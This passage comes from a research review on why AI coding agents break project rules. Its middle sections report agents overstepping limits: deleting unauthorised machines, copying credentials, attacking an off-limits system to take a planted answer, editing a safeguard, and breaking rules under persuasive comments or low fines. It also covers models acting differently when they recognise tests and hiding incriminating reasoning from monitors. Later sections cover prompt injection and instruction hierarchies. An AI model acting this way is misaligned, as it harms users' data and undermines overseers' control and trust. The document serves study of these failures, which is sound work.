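The gap between what the model wrote and what it did doesn't show what its activations contained. The gap seems to come mainly from a failure to explore. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as the standard algorithm.

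In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. The agent moved through a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes on the activations before the model reasoned predicted whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy. They predicted the agent's exact position only 35% of the time, but were within one cell 96% of the time.

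They define the belief–action gap as

R = max_a E[g(next state after a)] − E[g(next state after the chosen action)]

where E averages over the positions that the probes consider possible, and g is the value the agent seems to place on each state, which the researchers inferred from its choices. R is zero if the agent picks the best action given its own apparent beliefs and values. On average, R was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes became less accurate over the same period, so better knowledge of the grid probably doesn't explain the improvement.

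The size of this gap is uncertain because g predicted the agent's choices poorly. It was right for only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of R may therefore reflect a bad estimate of what the agent values. Asking the model six questions about its surroundings while it reasoned gave a more direct result. Its preferred action changed from a good one to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way.

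Changing the model's written reasoning had a large effect on its actions. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-choice action was correct, the model switched to it every time its original preference was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that preference was at least 95%. Steering the activations towards a chosen action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have failed because they chose the wrong layer or direction, so it doesn't show that activations have no effect on the model's actions.

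Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, had more success with steering. A user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The message ends the same way in both cases, so only the opening shows what the user wants. In all six models, a probe could tell the two cases apart perfectly, even with wordings it had not seen in training. But some models often offered feedback to users who only wanted praise. The table shows how often the models avoided this.

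| Model | Default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had a clear gap to close. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe worked perfectly at layer 24, but steering at that layer hardly helped (67%), while steering at layer 28 worked every time. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the user's intent several layers before it acts on it. The delay is less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering already gave 77% at layer 10, close to the layer where the probe began to work. A delay may also be normal for information that models do use, and Kwon did not run the comparison that would settle this.

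The same steering also reduced criticism that users had explicitly asked for, from 77% to 7% of replies in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon shows that the steering direction differs from one that tracks only whether a reply contains feedback, but steering with it suppressed both wanted and unwanted feedback. Nobody had told the models to withhold feedback, so offering it broke no rule. When Kwon stated the user's intent in the system prompt, Qwen2.5-3B followed it 93% of the time.

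*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 17 fast systems and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 on tasks involving rules. Most of the fast systems were models that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. For each situation, the researchers asked separately for the next action and for relevant facts, such as whether the last action had succeeded. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

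These percentages are less striking than they sound. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations, so if reading and acting were unrelated, about 94% of its errors would follow correct reading. The actual figure was 85%, so misreading did make errors more likely. In addition, many of the actions counted as errors were not mistakes. In one of the three simulated environments, 96% of the "wrong" actions GPT-6.1 took after correct reading were as good as the listed answer.

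In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues gave the systems four rules in order and told them to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV, a commercial fast model, chose correctly every time when given a list of the relevant facts, but only 79% of the time when given the full record of events. In nearly all of its errors, it had read the facts correctly. When the researchers added JEV's own answers about those facts to the record, its accuracy rose to 97%. So JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. GPT-6.1 chose correctly from the full record 93% of the time, and it had read all four facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. The second explanation fits the fast models in this test much better than it fits the reasoning model.

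In another test, Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different tool call. Four strong, fast systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but changed the call in only 22% to 57% of cases. Coding agents fail in a similar way when they can restate a rule but still break it. The study measured only answers and choices, so it can't show where in the model the information went unused.

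### Does naming a forbidden word make it likelier?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the third explanation on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as a request for the capital of France. The model answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. The paper's first version, from January 2026, contained several errors, and Rana later corrected the code and reran every experiment.

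In the corrected results, violations depended on how likely the word was before anyone prohibited it. If P_0 is that original probability, the chance of a violation is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P_0))

which rises from 5% when P_0 is near zero to 45% when it is near one. This agrees with the finding from *Harness-IF* that agents break rules more often when the rules oppose their habits. The formula describes averages well but predicts individual prompts poorly.

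Naming the word sometimes made it more likely. This happened in 27.2% of the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 12.8% of the 1,876 where it didn't. That is about 410 prompts, or 16% of the total, and the model still obeyed in more than half of them. In most failures, the instruction made the word less likely or hardly changed its probability. For words with a P_0 of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a word usually has to stay likely for the model to produce it.

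The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so that pattern doesn't explain the failures. The difference appeared in the last six layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed harder towards the forbidden word in failures and attention pushed against it less. When Rana patched late activations from the run without the instruction into the run with it, the forbidden word's probability rose by up to 0.38 in successes, so the activations that were replaced had been suppressing the word. In failures the probability fell by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more likely. But the patching sample took equal numbers of prompts from each range of P_0, so it contained far more failures with unlikely words than the full set did, and naming the word tends to backfire in those cases.

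Rana did not test a prohibition that avoids naming the word, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from naming it. Obeying was also unusually hard in this task, because it often meant giving up the only correct answer. By contrast, a coding agent that can't use `print` has a good alternative in the logging module. In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, naming the forbidden words made small models avoid them far more often on average.

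### When does written reasoning help?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with this feature on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts in which a model followed every rule by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The net change was small because 10% to 20% of prompts switched between passing and failing, and the switches in each direction largely offset each other.

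Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points for rules that require planning or counting across the whole answer, such as a word limit or a number of placeholders. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points for rules on exact form, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the difference in those models partly reflects how the groups were chosen. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models provide a better test, and they showed the same pattern with the same groups. In those models, reasoning raised compliance with planning rules by 11 to 20 points and lowered compliance with exact-form rules by 5 to 10.

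Much of the harm came from longer answers, which offer more chances for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form rules shrank to about 2 points. More recent results also suggest the harm isn't general. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning greatly improved strict formatting in *Humanity's First Exam*. In the Taboo experiment, gpt-oss-20b avoided forbidden words much more often when it could reason first.

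A model can write about a rule in its reasoning and then break it in its answer. Senthil Kumar used another model to score how closely the most relevant passage of the reasoning matched the rule. For planning rules, this score had almost no correlation with compliance (r ≈ 0.02). The 39 planning cases that passed without reasoning but failed with it had the highest average score of any group. However, the score measures only whether a passage is on topic, not whether the plan in it is good.

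Senthil Kumar took cases where only one of the two modes obeyed the rule, and copied ("patched") activations from the compliant mode's processing of the prompt into the other mode. At least one such patch restored compliance in 52% of cases with exact-form rules but only 31% of cases with planning rules. Reasoning may therefore help with planning rules largely while the model is writing it, an effect that patching prompt activations can't reproduce.

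### Following a rule without being able to list it

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* found the opposite of the usual gap. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar made it much better at leaving those ingredients out of its own recipes but worse at listing them. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for leaving them out, was about as effective at keeping them out but lowered the average number it could list even further, from 0.48 before training to 0.07.

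The training seems to have made the model less likely to use the ingredients' names in general, rather than teaching it a rule about its own cooking. Before training, when asked what a professional chef would use, the model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. After training, it did so for 36%, or 14% with reinforcement learning. A model that avoids the word "garlic" everywhere will also have trouble naming garlic as something it avoids. The untrained model had no prohibited ingredients to report, so the fall from 0.48 is not quite a loss of self-knowledge.

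The trained model had trouble when asked to list the ingredients it avoids, but it could still describe its behavior when asked which ingredients it would personally use. Those answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient.

A model can therefore follow a rule it can't state, or state a rule it doesn't follow. The recipe rule was an example of the first case, because it was in the weights and no text in the context stated it. A project's logging rule can lead to the second, because it is in the context, where the model can copy it on request but has to apply it against a habit in the weights. If a team asks an agent which rules it follows, the agent's list could include rules it breaks and leave out habits it acquired in training.

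### From small models to coding agents

All of these experiments on activations used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The tasks involved single answers, grid worlds or short messages, and none involved editing code under a standing rule. The experiments show that a model can represent information without acting on it, but not how often this happens in a frontier coding agent.

Some of the effects seem to shrink in stronger models. Kwon found no clear gap in Qwen2.5-14B, and GPT-6.1's errors on ordered rules were mostly misreadings. But neither study included long sessions with tools, where frontier agents still break rules. Companies can examine their own models directly, and Anthropic found that one of its models represented its actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The next section covers this case.

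Researchers could test the three explanations on an open coding model with the gift-note task. They would record activations at every point where the agent reports something, and train a probe to detect whether the logging rule applies. If the rule gets too little attention, the probe should tend to fail just before the agent writes `print`, and raising the rule's attention scores should prevent the violation. If the model has the information but it doesn't affect the action, the probe should work equally well before a `print` and before a call to the logging module. If naming `print` in the rule causes violations, they should fall when the rule is reduced to "use the logging module for all output".

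## Do agents break rules in order to finish the task?

An agent may have the migrations rule in its context, recognize that it applies, and still edit an old migration because that is the quickest way to make the gift note work. Agents in *Unfinished-Bench* most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule, and agents in RepoComplianceBench rarely abandoned a fix when the project banned AI contributions. This may be because training rewards agents for finishing tasks and gives little weight to the rules they break along the way.

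### The training argument

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In coding tasks, the score often depends on whether the finished program passes its tests.

Take a point where the agent can either keep a rule or break it. Let π be the probability that it breaks the rule, and let q_B and q_K be the probabilities that the tests pass after it breaks the rule and after it keeps it. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is

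J = π·q_B + (1 − π)·q_K

and the effect of breaking the rule more often is

dJ/dπ = q_B − q_K

Training pushes π up when this difference is positive and down when it is negative.

The reward affects the web shop's three rules differently. The tests pass whether the new code uses `print` or the logging module, so q_B equals q_K and the reward doesn't change which one the agent uses. As with Shin's theorem on text-only rewards, this permits violations but doesn't cause them. Running the tests before committing helps the agent catch mistakes, so q_K is higher than q_B and the reward favors following the rule even though it doesn't check for compliance. The migrations rule makes the task harder. If the feature passes 90% of the time when the agent edits an old migration, and 80% when it fits the note into an existing column, training favors breaking the rule by 0.1.

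A developer can counter this by checking for violations. If the check catches a share d of them and subtracts a penalty c each time, the effect becomes

dJ/dπ = q_B − q_K − d·c

With a penalty of 0.2 and a check that catches a quarter of violations, the expected penalty d·c is 0.05, and training still favors editing the migration. If the check catches three quarters, d·c is 0.15 and training favors following the rule. An imperfect check can be enough, but only if the expected penalty is larger than what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

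The argument explains what happens in the web shop only if two further assumptions hold. First, the agent must sometimes break rules during training, since training can't reinforce something the agent never tries. Second, the habit must carry over to new rules that a team writes after training. An agent might learn something as broad as "get past whatever is in the way", or only a few tricks that worked on its training tasks.

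The recipe study showed directly that rewarding compliance can teach a small model a rule. The other half of the argument, that rewarding only the outcome makes agents break rules, is mostly inferred from how finished models behave. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, penalizing violations in only one copy, and comparing the two on rules that neither had seen. The comparisons AI companies publish are between successive models, which differ in many other ways.

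### Persistence in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of that model family, compares the family's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5. OpenAI took records of internal coding sessions, removed the last turn from each, and had each model write a new one while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor model then rated any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

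Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use inside the company. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on physical ones) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a series of jobs running, and Sol copied login credentials between machines without permission. Sol was trying to do what the user had asked in both cases, and OpenAI doesn't mention a rule that explicitly forbade either action.

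OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. It also found that these effects can be stronger when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. This complicates the training argument, because some of the push to finish may come from developers' prompts, which change behavior without changing the weights.

A separate test measured whether models could complete a task without overwriting someone else's changes to the files. For earlier models, OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt. It tried to train this caution into GPT-5.6 while making the model more autonomous. Sol avoided overwriting the changes in 83% of attempts, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model solved the task without overwriting them in 44% of attempts.

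### Fewer violations in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with Sol on several tests of restraint:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed a command that a safety reviewer had just denied | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
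| Attacked an off-limits system that held the answer to a very hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a level 1 or 2 flag in simulated coding sessions | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Received a flag at level 3 or above in the same sessions | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each task was a single resampled turn, so the risk over a whole session is higher. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 turns is about 47% for Astra and 74% for Sol.

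The test with very hard problems is the most relevant to the training argument. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that was outside the assignment. It built the test after OpenAI agents working on similar problems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sol tried to get the planted answer in more than half of its attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of attempts, so it usually failed the task rather than take the planted answer. OpenAI did not train on this test, but it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks.

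This is what we would expect if penalties in training carried over to new situations. It isn't proof, because OpenAI changed much else at the same time. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements ranging from pre-training text to the grading in reinforcement learning, and the published results don't show which ones mattered.

The size of the improvement also varies a lot. Astra scored zero on two tests built around one particular barrier, but in simulated everyday coding its serious flags only halved and its minor flags fell by 30%. Astra may have learned to recognize certain kinds of trap better than it learned restraint in general. False alarms could also make the improvement look smaller than it is. If 20 of each model's serious flags were mistakes by the monitor, the real number would have fallen by 74%, from 53 to 14.

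Another possibility is that Astra behaves better when it recognizes a test. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness stated in its reasoning doesn't explain the difference, though unstated awareness might. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own short evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

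The monitor may be a bigger problem because it flagged misalignment based on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. Tests that measure actions directly, such as attacks on the planted answer, are more reliable evidence.

Astra also did worse than Sol in one respect, receiving more flags for searching for credentials. In one of OpenAI's examples of a serious flag, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes to a live system directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only reviewed code through, and Astra changed it to make an exception. As in the migrations case, a rule blocked the task and the agent altered the rule. But here the user had asked for something the safeguard didn't allow, and Astra may have taken the request as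 permission.

### Unclear limits and explicit bans

That example shows why it helps to separate three things that look like rule-breaking in a trace. In defiance, the agent recognizes that a rule forbids an action and takes it anyway. In a permissive reading, the limit is unclear and the agent interprets it in favor of the task. In an honest error, the agent acts on a false belief that, if true, would have made the action fine.

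OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. It writes in both system cards that models assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. If this is right, stating the limit explicitly should stop most of the violations.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this on Astra. It simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the written scope of the exercise didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The outside projects were also simulated.

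On these figures, about 97% of the attacks depended on the limit being unclear. But in a subset of runs especially likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including in some cases where it had identified them as automated, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. The two remaining attacks under the explicit ban are the clearest candidates for defiance, and with 500 runs the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

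Tests of other models in simulated office work gave similar results. Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tasks without written rules on when to ask for approval, and in 7.4% with them. The rate fell from 24.6% to 4.6% for Terra and from 33.5% to 5.3% for Luna, two smaller models in the same family. The written rules didn't reduce improper data disclosure by Astra, which occurred in 4.3% of tasks without them and 4.5% with them. OpenAI deliberately included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources in the tasks, so some of these cases may have been accidental.

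Anthropic reports evidence that looks more like defiance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes reckless or destructive actions that served a user's goal and that the model was aware were transgressive. If the model was aware of this, neither forgetting nor an honest error can explain those actions. But the activation experiments in the previous section showed that a model can represent information without using it, so a model may represent an action as transgressive without having weighed the rule against the task and decided to break it.

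According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the company uses "reckless" to describe ignoring safety constraints that are either explicitly stated or common sense. An agent that ignores an unstated, commonsense constraint may be interpreting its instructions permissively rather than defying them.

Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5.

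Version 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low. That judgment concerns overall risk, and a low-risk model could still break a fair number of ordinary project rules.

### Rules that conflict with a model's values

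Pressure to finish can't explain every violation, because agents also break rules that don't keep them from completing the task. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that favored one value over another, such as usefulness over privacy. The agents could build the requested feature whether or not they obeyed.

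Each rule was in an AGENTS.md file, which the harness placed in the system prompt. The agent then received twelve programming requests in random order. After each one, a script checked whether the agent's code followed the rule. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against the rule, some written as casual tips from a colleague and others as stern notices about audits and fines. The researchers also reversed each rule and its comments, and ran every version ten times with each of three models.

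| The rule required the agent to | The comments argued for | Result with the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on user records without anonymizing them | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule |
| Anonymize user records | Usefulness | Only Grok Code Fast 1 clearly drifted |
| Write test passwords into the code | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rule more and more often |
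| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Little drift |
| Rely on a stored login check to save time | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request |
| Repeat the login check for sensitive operations | Speed | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymizing when there were no comments, but almost always broke it when comments favored anonymizing. When the rule instead required anonymizing and the comments opposed it, the model almost never broke the rule. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to break rules that conflict with their strongly held values, such as privacy and security.

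The comments may explain part of this asymmetry. A notice that auditors have found a serious privacy breach gives a plausible reason why an old instruction no longer applies. It is harder to write as convincing a notice for exposing private data to save time. An agent that follows the privacy notice might be responding to the better argument, or to what looks like a newer instruction from the company's lawyers. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people rate how convincing each comment is, then compare only comments with similar ratings.

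Violations also tended to increase over the twelve requests, but the agent had read more comments and written more code as the requests went on, so the study can't show which of the two mattered. Some violations may not have been deliberate. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the required passwords even when no comments argued against them, but a judge model used to detect intentional violations found none in those cases. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these were failures of ability. Each experiment also had only ten runs, so even where all ten broke the rule, the true rate could be as low as 69%.

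An agent that won't follow an instruction to write passwords into code may be protecting its team from a bad rule. But anyone who can add a comment to the project could use the same tendency to get the agent to break a legitimate one.

### A regulation that raises the price

A rule can also worsen the result of a task without preventing the agent from completing it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing chatbots for a company. The system prompt contained an environmental regulation on large purchases, and suppliers with the necessary certificate charged nearly twice as much as those without it. A chatbot could therefore complete any purchase legally, but complying with the regulation cost more.

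Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the most and least compliant models differed by 46 percentage points. The study compared the models' behavior with three theories of why people obey the law. Deterrence theory holds that people obey when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by disobeying. Legitimacy theories hold that people obey authorities they accept as rightful, and expressive law theories hold that a law also works by stating what society expects. Each theory explained some of the results.

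One finding was that stating the penalty can lower compliance. Suppose certified goods cost $190,000, uncertified goods cost $100,000, and the fine is $20,000. Even if the company is certain to be caught, breaking the law saves $70,000. If the prompt contains only "you must use a certified supplier", the model has no fine to weigh against the savings. Adding the fine can lead the model to treat the rule as one more cost to compare, and a low fine then favors breaking it.

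Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it more readily when the penalty was low or the wording wasn't a command. Across the twelve models, financial incentives, a manager's demands, information about how peers had fared, and pressure from employees each caused large drops in compliance.

The training argument doesn't easily explain a spread this wide unless the companies reward very different things. They may well, but neither benchmark scores nor the companies' own descriptions of their later training predicted which models would comply. A team therefore can't infer from published training methods whether an agent will follow its rules. The results also come from chatbots handling purchases, so they don't show how often coding agents break rules to finish a task.

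### Deleted files and honest errors

Some dramatic failures involve no conflict between a rule and the task. On September 25, 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, or copy, of the project, though SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote another one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear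 as an ordinary subfolder. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The script also damaged the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The estimate of the loss comes from the developer's analysis, which nobody has independently confirmed.

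The request concerned only the copy, and the agent seems to have been trying to delete only that. It wrongly believed that everything that appeared inside the copy's folder belonged to the copy. Neither account mentions a written rule against touching the live files, but such a rule probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent had no reason to think it was about to break it. Sol's cleanup of the machines is a less clear case. If Sol believed that machines 5, 6 and 7 were the ones the user meant, the cleanup was partly a mistake, but Sol knew that their names didn't match and could have asked.

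In two incidents from August 2026, an agent deleted the wrong directory because of a mistake about what a name or folder referred to. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss caused by a clash between variables in the code.

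Training could still play a part in such errors, though this is again an inference. Checking where a folder's links lead takes an extra step and rarely changes whether a task passes its tests, so a reward based only on the outcome does little to teach an agent to check. But careful human programmers have made the same mistake with linked folders. OpenAI counts carelessness with destructive actions as a form of misaligned behavior, alongside getting around restrictions and deceiving users.

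## What makes agents follow rules more reliably?

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason the agent broke the rule. Rewording the migrations rule does nothing if the harness never loaded it, and loading it may not help if the agent edits the folder anyway to finish the task. The easiest remedies change the text the agent receives. Others use ordinary software to check the agent's actions, or change the model through training.

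### Finding rules the agent would miss

Yang and colleagues found that unaided agents rarely opened the files that held a project's contribution rules. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that collects such rules before the agent starts work. It extracts some from contributor guides and settings files and infers others from patterns in the code. It then searches the project for counterexamples and gives the agent the surviving rules, sorted by the folders they apply to.

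The templating library Jinja, for example, requires a changelog entry for every code change. Without RepoNorm, an agent added a feature that passed all 171 functional checks but did not update the changelog.

He and colleagues tested three models on 121 tasks. RepoNorm raised compliance by 7% to 11% overall, and by 32% to 45% for contribution requirements such as the changelog entry. These are relative gains, so a model that had followed half of the rules would follow about 54% or 55% of them with RepoNorm. But about 14% of the RepoNorm rules in a sample were wrong, so an agent that obeyed all of RepoNorm's rules would sometimes follow a rule the project doesn't have.

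### Wording the rule

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested whether the phrasing of a rule matters. They took 86 tasks from the benchmark that Gloaguen and colleagues had built and added one line to the end of each project's context file. The line required the `# @tracked` comment from McMillan's study, in one of four wordings:

- direct: add the comment to every Python function you add or modify;
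- with a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched;
- conditional: if you add or modify a Python function, add the comment;
- prohibition: never add or modify a Python function without the comment.

Each agent attempted each task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

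| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In the first three rows, the conditional wording did significantly worse than both the direct wording and the one with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it must first judge whether the condition holds. Similarly, models in AGENTIF followed many conditional rules once the condition was removed. But the direct wording also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies, so it requires much the same judgment. The word "if" may instead make the rule look optional.

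Giving a reason for a rule didn't change compliance for Claude Opus 5, lowered it by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b. A team that shares one file among several agents therefore can't assume that giving reasons helps.

The drop from 71.6% to 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't show that models follow requirements better than prohibitions, because "never … without" expresses a requirement as a double negative, unlike a plain ban on `print`. The study also tested only one sentence of each kind, so a difference may come from that sentence rather than from the style. Wording matters little if an agent hardly follows the rule. Both open models stayed below 21% with every wording, though the study can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

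### Ranking the sources of instructions

When two instructions conflict, better wording doesn't settle which one the agent should follow, so AI companies train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest priority: system messages from the model provider, messages from the application's developer, the user's messages, and text that tools return. The hierarchy's main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text meant to take control of the agent.

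They define the ranking as a process of elimination. Let B_0 be all possible responses, and C_i the responses that satisfy the source at rank i. Going down the ranks,

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

Suppose the system prompt forbids uploading files and the user asks for the gift note. Some responses satisfy both instructions, so both count. If a file in the project then contains an order to upload the customer database, the agent should ignore it because it conflicts with the ban on uploads. An agent that applied the formula literally would obey any order in a file that didn't conflict with a higher-priority instruction. OpenAI's published rules for its models are stricter and give text from tools no authority of its own.

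Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking by having another model write lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked rule. A script scored the responses. Average success across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but GPT-5-Mini's win rate against the older model o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how reliably 32 model configurations follow the ranking, using 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's task over text from tools in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, so most failures came from the conflict, not from an inability to do the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in tool output but followed the system prompt only 93.1%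 of the time.

Adding an instruction to the system prompt to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models also followed narrow bans more often than broad ones, with 89.5% compliance for a ban on one tool and 53.2% for a ban on all tools.

The hierarchy doesn't resolve some conflicts in coding agents. Claude Code and Codex both deliver the context file as a user message, so it has the same rank as the developer's request. If the request needs a change in the migrations folder and the context file forbids it, ranking by message type doesn't determine which to follow. In the Harness-IF pilot, the two sources were nearly tied. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that agents need more than a few fixed ranks, because they receive instructions from many sources with different levels of trust.

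### When the written rule is out of date

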